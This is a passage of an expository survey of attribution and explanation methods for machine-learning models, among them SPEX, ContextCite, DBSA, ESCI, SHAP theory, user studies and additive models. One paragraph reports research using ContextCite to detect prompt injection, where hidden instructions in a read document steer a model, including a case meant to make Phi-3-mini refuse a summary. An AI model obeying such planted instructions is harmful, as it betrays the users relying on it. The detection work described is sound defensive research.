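Flipping each of the d components separately would take d rounds. SPEX instead chooses the flips using an error-correcting code, a tool from digital communications for recovering messages from noisy signals. This takes about t log d rounds, where t is roughly the size of the largest group SPEX can find. Kang and colleagues set t to 5.

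The method works with about 1,000 components, while earlier methods for finding interactions handled only around 20. On long inputs, its surrogate reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each component separately. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the most important group of three matched the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and asked whether it was true that "you should not pull the lever". The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. According to SPEX, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed it towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model responding to the familiar version of the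 puzzle, though one example doesn't prove it.

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 components, though only about 50% more for 1,000. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of queries roughly tenfold by exploiting a second regularity. Large coefficients tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three matters, so do the pairs within it. They tested this on 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning. For each important group, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the smaller group was also important. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were.

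Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure because they add one component at a time. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks, fits boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the trees' accuracy. Fumagalli and colleagues use ProxySPEX for the tree-fitting step of OddSHAP.

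Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear surrogate of the kind ContextCite uses. ProxySPEX kept improving as queries were added, while the linear surrogate stopped. But the hierarchy is only a tendency. If three words affected the output together but not alone or in pairs, the trees would probably miss them.

Butler and colleagues used between 2d log₂ d and 8d log₂ d queries for d components. For 100 components, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, or 40 to 170 times as many as ContextCite's 32. It makes sense to start with ContextCite for most questions about which sentences influenced an answer. The extra queries are worth making if ContextCite's surrogate predicts held-out masks poorly, or if the components are words.

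### When the service returns only text

ContextCite works with any language model in principle, but the service must report the probability of an answer that the user supplies, as well as accept prompts and return answers. SPEX and ProxySPEX also need this probability when the output is generated text. For GPT-4o mini, a closed model, Kang and colleagues asked for a one-word answer and compared the log-probabilities of "True" and "False". This works only for very short answers, and only if the service reveals token probabilities.

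Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) describe their method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* as model-agnostic, but it needs the probability of every possible next token. They note that these probabilities are easy to get when the model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's service.

Someone who receives only text from the model has to generate new answers and judge how close they are to the original. They can convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the angle between embeddings. They can also ask a separate model whether the new answer entails the original statement. The choice matters because "The shop shuts at eight" and "The shop shuts at nine" probably have similar embeddings, but neither entails the other.

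*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents DBSA, a method that uses embeddings. DBSA replaces one token at a time with another close in meaning and generates several answers to both the original and the altered prompt. The token has an effect if the two sets of answers differ from each other more than answers to the original prompt differ among themselves. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

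DBSA needs only text from the model being explained, plus a separate embedding model. Its main strength is that it handles randomness explicitly, because a single pair of answers can't separate an effect from noise. But it changes one token at a time, so it can overlook a fact that the prompt states twice. It also takes many queries. A 200-token prompt would need about 12,000, with three neighbours per token and 20 answers for each neighbour.

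The evidence for DBSA is thin. Rauba and colleagues give examples, such as a request for legal advice in which the answer depended on the person's name, but they don't compare DBSA with other methods. They also ranked the words of a medical prompt by their effect on each of seven models. The correlations between the models' rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. They take this as a sign that the models differ, but noisy rankings would also correlate weakly.

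In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) present ESCI, a method that, once trained, can explain a new prompt without querying the language model. ESCI collects 20,000 answers from the model in advance and trains a surrogate to tell genuine pairs of prompts and answers from mismatched ones. It then trains a second network to pick the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the answer.

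ESCI uses patterns in other prompts to predict which sentences mattered, without altering the prompt it explains. It could therefore miss anything unusual about that prompt. It also has to be retrained for each model and type of task.

To test it, Rezaee and colleagues asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They measured how well a sentence was preserved when the model saw only the facts that a method had selected, and subtracted the same measure for when it saw only the other facts. The table gives this difference under both ways of comparing answers, and higher is better. "Text-only LIME" generates a new answer for every mask and measures how much of the original answer remains.

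| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, entailment | Llama-3.1-8B, embeddings | Gemma-2-9B, entailment | Gemma-2-9B, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.023 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.250 | 0.298 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.247 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | 0.289 | −0.065 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.283 | −0.152 |

Text-only LIME beat ESCI in every column. The ranking of ESCI and simple word matching between facts and answer depends on the comparison measure. Word matching does worse than ESCI on entailment but about ten times better on embeddings, probably because repeated wording raises embedding scores.

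ESCI's advantage is that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that its total falls below LIME's after 20 prompts, but they allow LIME 1,000 queries per prompt. If a sparse surrogate could manage with 32, as ContextCite does, the threshold would rise to 625 prompts. Newly generated answers are noisier than the probabilities ContextCite uses, so the real threshold is probably between 20 and 625.

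Text-only queries can also test a model's reasoning. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) has a language model write variants of a problem, then records which reasoning steps still work on them. This shows where a solution method fails, but it doesn't attribute an answer to parts of the prompt, and it requires reference solutions.

### What deletion does to a prompt

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. If the answer then changes, the deleted sentence gets credit for information in the next one.

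Deleting words is more disruptive because a random mask removes about half of them and leaves broken grammar. SPEX fills each gap with a placeholder token, the textual equivalent of the grey patches in RISE. This preserves the word order but gives the model text unlike anything people write.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid both deletion and placeholders. Their attribution for a token is

log [ P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

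To get the lower probability, they average over every token that could fill the position, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. This is conditional replacement, as in some versions of SHAP. It is the cleanest of these options in theory, but the average covers the model's whole vocabulary, often tens of thousands of tokens, and requires the full probabilities, which many services withhold.

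Even a clean deletion doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France, deleting that sentence will hardly affect the answer. In the biography test, Rezaee and colleagues removed the facts that ESCI had selected, but sentences still scored 0.51 for Llama and 0.57 for Gemma on entailment. They attribute such results to the models' memory, though the scoring may also be responsible. It left out the "neutral" verdict, so a biography that omitted a fact still had to count as partly entailing or contradicting it.

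### Influence and support

A sentence can influence an answer without supporting it. If a report says that sales "fell to 40 million" and the model writes that they fell by 40 million, ContextCite should give the report's sentence a high score because it led to the error, even though it doesn't support the answer. Conversely, a sentence that fully supports the answer can score close to zero if the model would have given the same answer without it.

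Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the two relations contributive and corroborative attribution. The citations in a chatbot's answer are usually meant to be corroborative, so ContextCite's scores shouldn't be presented as citations. The scores can also miss indirect influence. In the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence. ContextCite holds that sentence fixed while it explains the second, so it may find no source for the age.

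An answer may be wrong if the sentences that most influenced it don't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the most influential sentences for each of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, these checks distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than checks against the whole context. The model was also more accurate when it answered again from only the most influential sentences, probably because this removed distractions. Answering again can't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences the first time.

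Influence is what matters in detecting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model will read. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90% of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini and 85% of computer-optimised ones, though each figure comes from only about 20 cases. On Llama-3-8B, it ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks.

In one case, ContextCite appeared to miss an attack that the researchers had inserted into an article about the town of Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model did refuse, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model still refused after the researchers removed the attack, so the attack was not necessary for the refusal.

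## Tests of accuracy and usefulness

Two methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four thought the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things, so they compared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

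### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. They used enough samples that random noise was probably not the main cause of the differences between the methods' explanations.

- **Criminal defendants (seven columns).** For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for at least some defendants.
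- **News articles.** For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations.
- **Photographs.** LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same superpixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some measures of agreement can be high by chance. One measure used on the defendants' data was the share of the top five features that two methods had in common. The data had seven columns, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

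To see how people settle disagreements between explanations, the researchers showed 25 participants, about half from industry, pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and the least popular gradient method in 7%. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition is risky because people often want an explanation to find out whether the model uses something unexpected.

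Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% had no principled approach, therefore refers to 12 people.

### When a disagreement is an error

Two explanations of the same prediction can have opposite signs even when both are exact. Suppose a model prices flats at £3,000 per square metre, and the flats in the background data average 60 square metres. For a flat of 40 square metres, the gradient is +£3,000 per square metre, because one more square metre would raise the predicted price by that much. The SHAP value is 3,000 × (40 − 60) = −£60,000, which is negative because the flat is smaller than average.

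Similarly, each symptom's attribution in the sickness score was −3 with one-at-a-time removal and +1 with Kernel SHAP, without any sampling noise. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties the user prefers. That is fair for exact attributions, but users normally get estimates, which can be wrong.

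A user can find out why two explanations disagree with fairly little effort. If the disagreement shrinks as the number of samples grows, it came from sampling error. If it disappears when both methods use the same components, replacement values and output scale, it came from those settings. If it remains, the user can work out what each number implies about the model's output and test that by querying the model. One person interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial. If both describe what would happen without the bankruptcy, at least one is wrong, and querying the model once with the bankruptcy removed shows which.

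*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This could help if the resulting model is simpler, but agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. For example, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite's regression agreed about the sickness score, but neither showed the interaction.

### Models with known answers

Researchers can find out which explanation is right by testing the methods on a model whose workings are known, as in the 2016 LIME experiments, which used classifiers restricted to ten words. These tests work best for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the model uses a feature at all.

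Models whose workings are fully known are less helpful for checking the size or sign of an attribution. In the flat-pricing model, the correct attribution could be +£3,000 or −£60,000, depending on the question it is meant to answer. The researcher has to choose that question before scoring the methods, and the choice can determine which method scores best.

Researchers normally do not know the correct explanation for a real black box, so they test an explanation by altering the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Deletion and insertion are two such tests.

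### Whether accuracy measures agree

These measures can contradict each other too. Take two explanations of the sickness score, one that gives each symptom −3 and one that gives each +1, and use them to predict what happens when symptoms are removed:

| Symptoms removed | Actual change in score | Predicted by (−3, −3) | Predicted by (+1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Both | −2 | +6 | −2 |

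A measure that removes one symptom at a time would give the explanation (−3, −3) a perfect score, while a measure that removes both at once would give (+1, +1) a perfect score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing definitions of accuracy can reverse the ranking of two explanations in this way. A developer or auditor who chooses the definition therefore partly determines which explanation ranks higher.

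*DocXEval* (2026) tested how well accuracy measures agree when ranking explanation methods for models that interpret documents. One measure, sensitivity-n, checks whether the summed attributions of a group of features match the effect of removing that group. Its rankings had a moderate correlation, around 0.5 to 0.65, with those of several other measures. Two measures, infidelity and monotonicity, had no correlation with the rest. Infidelity is the squared error when an explanation is used to predict the effect of random alterations to the input. Monotonicity checks whether the output keeps rising as features are restored in order of importance. Both also distinguished poorly between explanation methods, so their lack of agreement is probably at least partly noise.

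The settings used for each measure also matter. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a new measure with five established ones. It computed one of these, infidelity, by adding slight random noise to the features, and another, faithfulness correlation, by replacing 30% of the features with their training averages. There is no strong reason to expect these two to agree, because one tests small changes and the other large ones. The new measure turns a method's explanations into a predictor and tests how well that predictor matches the black box on unseen inputs. This is closer to what many users want, since they read explanations of a few cases to anticipate others.

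A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and one-at-a-time removal on 32 datasets. They compared cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend more on the dataset's complexity and how its features were distributed than on the models' accuracy.

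The sensible approach is to choose a measure that alters inputs in the way the user cares about. Averaging several measures would hide that they assess different things.

### Why SHAP can't tell you what happens nearby

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from SHAP values can be no better than guesses: that raising a feature with a positive value would raise the output, and that a feature with a value of zero has no effect. As an example of the second, it cites research on clinical trials in which a team concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

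A small example shows why. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone. In the background data, half of the applicants earn £30,000 and half earn £50,000. The applicant earns £30,000. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Score at £29,000 | Score at £30,000 | Score at £31,000 | Score at £50,000 | Background average | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 50 | 51 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
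| B | 51 | 50 | 49 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| C | 49 | 50 | 51 | 30 | 40 | +10 |

A small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but the SHAP value is −10 for both. A small raise has the same effect under models A and C, but their SHAP values have opposite signs. The SHAP value depends on the score at £50,000, which is unrelated to the effect of a small raise.

The theorem generalises this example. It makes four assumptions:

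- The attribution method is complete, which is another name for local accuracy: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the background average.
- The method is also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
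- The model could be any of a fairly rich class, which includes functions that behave as the user suspects near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

A user who sees only the attribution wants to tell two kinds of model behaviour apart, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". For either behaviour, the proof constructs a model that behaves that way near the input and has any chosen attribution. It starts with a model that depends on one feature and fixes its behaviour near the input. It then changes the model's output further from the input until the background average gives the chosen attribution. A method that satisfies completeness and linearity must report that value. Since a rising model and a falling model can have the same attribution, no rule for reading attributions can tell them apart.

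In statistical terms, let specificity be the user's chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal replacement. It doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, because they aren't complete. It also doesn't cover SHAP with conditional replacement, which breaks linearity because it can give credit to a feature the model never uses.

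### How much this matters in practice

The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For one simple family of curves, they proved that the attribution and the slope have different signs 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

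These experiments are somewhat unfair to SHAP. The test of direction treated a higher SHAP value as stronger evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. This reading is wrong even for the flat-pricing model, where a small flat has a negative SHAP value although more space always raises the price. Someone who knew the flat was smaller than average could have worked out the right direction from that value. So the experiments are good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, but weaker evidence that the values contain no useful information about typical models.

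### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can query the bank's model can tell A from B with one request for the score at £31,000. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model about it.

They also worked out how many queries it takes to find out whether a feature has any effect. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. The analyst tries n random values within a distance δ of the input and looks for a change in the output. This never reports an effect that isn't there, and it detects an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

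1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a 90% chance of detection takes about 20,000 queries.

For a specific what-if question about one or two features, querying the model directly is more reliable than SHAP and takes less computation. Attributions are more useful when the user doesn't yet know what to ask, because they can suggest which features to test.

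### Checking explanations from someone else

A company that provides explanations may have a reason to mislead, and researchers have shown that developers can build biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations don't reveal the bias. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether outsiders could detect false explanations by pooling all the explanations they receive.

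In one auditing framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model within it. An anchor fits this description well, since its rule is that the prediction stays the same throughout the region. The auditor receives a random set of cases, each with the model's decision and explanation, but can't choose the cases. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall in its region.

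Let λ be the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ, and that a number of this order is enough. An anchor that covers a tenth of applicants is easy to check, since 1,000 decisions would include about 100 relevant ones.

The regions can be far smaller when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either errs on at least a sixth of the cases there or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Rejected applicants who compared their letters would almost never find two letters they could use to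 test the same explanation.

Passing such an audit wouldn't prove that an explanation is honest, because a rule can match the model and still mislead. SHAP values can't be audited this way, since they don't specify a region or a rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even letting them submit inputs of their choice would help, because they could then create cases inside the region instead of waiting for them to turn up.

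### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation can be accurate without being useful to people. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics did two kinds of task. In one, they studied examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input.

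The design fixed several problems with earlier tests. Each student first did the task without explanations, so the researchers could measure what the explanations added. The model was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half, so guessing the true answer didn't help. And students had to answer every question, unlike in the Anchors user study. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

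| Method | Tables (70.7% without explanations) | Film reviews (62.7% without explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (± 8.8) | +1.0 (± 9.6) |
| Anchors | +5.0 (± 8.6) | +1.7 (± 9.4) |

LIME's gain on tabular data was the only clear one among ten combinations of method and data. With ten comparisons, one result this strong could easily be luck. The intervals are too wide to rule out useful gains from the other methods.

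An Anchors rule doesn't help users when the anchor is missing from the altered text, as happened in one failure. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review shown to the students replaced that word with "teary". Only 7 of 13 answers were right after explanations from the various methods.

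The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings didn't predict whether a student answered correctly. Developers therefore can't rely on users' ratings to tell which explanations are useful.

Experts misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used the SHAP software and a second tool, InterpretML, to look for common problems in data and models. They observed 11 people at work and surveyed 197. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, often didn't understand them well, and couldn't use them effectively to find faults. InterpretML displayed a type of model designed to be readable, so these difficulties weren't limited to post-hoc explanations.

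### Fraud analysts at work

People rarely need to predict a model's output in their work. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on a real task. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 online purchases for which a retailer's model gave uncertain predictions. They saw the transaction alone, then the transaction with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations came from LIME or from one of two methods specific to decision trees, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP.

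*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and 500 transactions per condition. The new study used the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas half of the purchases in the first study were fraudulent. It also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and it measured lost revenue, counting missed fraud more heavily than a blocked sale. Some conditions used fake explanations that listed random or plainly irrelevant features.

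| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| With score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
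| With score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to no better than chance. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.

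In the second study, the score saved analysts almost 30 seconds per transaction, and adding explanations reduced that saving without improving decisions. Real explanations did no better than random ones. Lost revenue is a better measure than accuracy here, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been correct about 85% of the time.

Explanations made the analysts feel more certain. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone. This is worrying because people who feel more certain without deciding better may be less likely to question the model.

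Both studies had only three analysts, so neither provides much evidence about people in general. In the second study, the analysts saw SHAP explanations first and random ones last, so they may have become faster at ignoring explanations. Still, the studies used real professionals, real data and a deployed model, and found no good evidence that these explanations helped.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

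Newer work has paid more attention to what would have happened without an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments on decisions about text. In one, LIME's highlighting reliably helped people spot deceptive writing, but so did highlighting random words. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. If a study compares an explanation only with no explanation, any benefit it finds may therefore have nothing to do with the explanation's accuracy.

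The task also has to be one where explanations can help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), online participants predicted whether students would finish their studies or drop out, with suggestions from an AI and SHAP explanations. In a preliminary study, people got slightly under 70% of cases right, while simple models got more than 95%. People would do best to always follow a model that accurate, and an explanation could only lead them to overrule it. The researchers therefore limited the AI to about 73% accuracy. This made the experiment more informative, but its results may not apply where the model is much better than its users.

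*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) controls for order effects by randomizing the order in which participants review cases with different kinds of Shapley explanation and with none, all in the same screen layout. The analysis separates the effect of the explanation from case difficulty, the participant's experience and repeated practice. It also tests whether the usual accuracy measures predict which explanations help people, the assumption behind most benchmarks.

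*Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first testing how people perform without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. This might have helped the fraud analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals the analysts already used, so they learned little from a list of those signals. In interviews, the analysts asked for other information, such as how the highlighted features related to their past decisions.

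## Models that explain themselves

Post-hoc explanations can be wrong because they are calculated separately from the prediction. In a self-explaining model, the explanation is a step in calculating the prediction, so the two can't be inconsistent. People can still misread such an explanation, or draw conclusions from it that the model's calculations don't support.

### Additive models

An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

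f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each term fᵢ can be plotted as a curve, and b is a constant. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum is usually the log-odds.

The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers developed, learns these curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses a single feature, and training cycles through the features, correcting a little of the remaining error each time. The finished model is very simple to run. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) describes it as looking up one constant contribution for the range each value falls in, then adding up the contributions.

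Suppose a bank's model calculates the log-odds that an applicant will repay. It starts at 1.0, then adds −0.4 for an income of £32,000, −0.9 for debts of £9,000 and +0.5 for six years in the same job. The total is 0.2, which is a probability of 0.55. Those numbers are the whole calculation, which is why *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the local explanations exact.

An exact explanation can still mislead when features are correlated. Suppose the bank records both gross and net salary, which rise and fall together. One model might add 2.0 for an applicant's gross salary and subtract 1.5 for net salary, while another adds 0.25 for each. The two models could make almost identical predictions for every real applicant, but the first seems to penalise net salary.

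A term in an additive model also describes the model, not the world. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on an additive model of pneumonia patients in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthma patients in the data had survived more often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, but doctors could see the faulty term and correct it.

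Developers often add terms for pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which they can plot as heat maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms of explainable boosting machines are often too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and close to as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms.

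### When SHAP recovers the model's own explanation

For an additive model without pair terms, Kernel SHAP's post-hoc explanation is almost the same as the model's own. With marginal replacement, the value function for a set S of kept features is

v(S) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) for i in S + Σ E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)] for i outside S

Adding feature i to S swaps the average of its term for the actual term and changes nothing else:

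v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

This difference is the same for every S, so it is also the average over all orders. The SHAP value is therefore the model's term minus that term's average. For the loan applicant, with invented averages:

| Feature | Model's term | Average term | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Debts | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Years in job | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
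| **Total** | **−0.8** | **+0.2** | **−1.0** |

The average log-odds are 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, and 1.2 − 1.0 gives the applicant's 0.2. If the developer centres each term to average zero over the background data, the SHAP values equal the terms.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this result and show that it holds however strongly the features are correlated, although with conditional replacement it requires independent features. When they ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on an additive model, the values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. The analyst has to explain the log-odds rather than the probability, because the probability is not a sum of separate terms.

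Kernel SHAP can differ from the model's own explanation when an additive model includes a pair term, as in the sickness score 5 · fever + 5 · cough − 8 · fever · cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the model's own explanation is +5, +5 and −8, but Kernel SHAP splits the −8 between the symptoms and reports +1 and +1. For a patient with only a fever, it gives fever +5. Fever's SHAP value therefore depends on the cough, so no single curve can represent it.

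Bordt and von Luxburg address this problem by extending Shapley values to groups of up to n features. The extension recovers the model's terms as long as none involves more than n features. With pairs allowed, it would return the +5, +5 and −8.

However, pair terms also make the model's own explanation ambiguous. Suppose half of all patients have each symptom, independently, and the developer centres the terms. The constant is then 3, and each symptom adds 0.5 if it is present and subtracts 0.5 if it is absent. The pair term is −2 if a patient has both symptoms or neither, and +2 if the patient has only one. This version, which matches SPEX's formula for the score, also gives the right answer for all four patients. "Fever adds 5" and "fever adds 0.5" both describe the same model exactly, so a reader needs to know which convention the software uses.

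### Self-explaining neural networks

Additive models work well for tables, where each column means something, but a curve for each pixel of a photograph would be useless. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a network that adds up concepts instead:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input, and θᵢ(x) is the concept's relevance. The explanation is the list of concepts with their relevances, and the network uses these same numbers to calculate its score. A neural network calculates new relevances for every input, whereas the coefficients of a linear model are fixed.

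Without a further constraint, the relevances could be meaningless. Take a model with one input that always outputs 10, and let the only concept be the input itself. The model fits the formula if θ(x) = 10/x. At x = 2 the relevance is 5, which suggests that raising x by 1 would add 5 to the output, when it would add nothing. Training therefore includes the penalty

‖ ∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x) ‖

where ∇f is the rate at which the output really changes with the input, and J is the rate at which the concepts change. In the example, the penalty is |0 − 5| = 5. When the penalty is small, the relevances behave like the coefficients of a linear model near the input.

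Experts can define the concepts, or the network can learn them. If the network learns them, training favours concepts that let another network reconstruct the input when only a few are active. To interpret a concept, users look at the training images that activate it most strongly. For handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes. For small colour photographs, the concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network mistook one deer for a ship, apparently because the blue background counted against "deer".

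A user who names a concept after looking at a few pictures can easily get it wrong. The explanation also doesn't show why the network assigned each relevance. In "never fails to impress", the network could give "fails" a positive relevance because of "never", but the explanation would leave that out.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found their network's explanations much more stable than those of LIME and Kernel SHAP, partly because their training method rewards stability. They also gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only 100 samples per explanation, and sampling noise probably made both look less stable than they are.

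The penalty reduced accuracy slightly on easy tasks. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one. On the colour photographs, accuracy was 78.6%, which was normal for a network of that size but far below the best networks of the time.

### Concept bottleneck models

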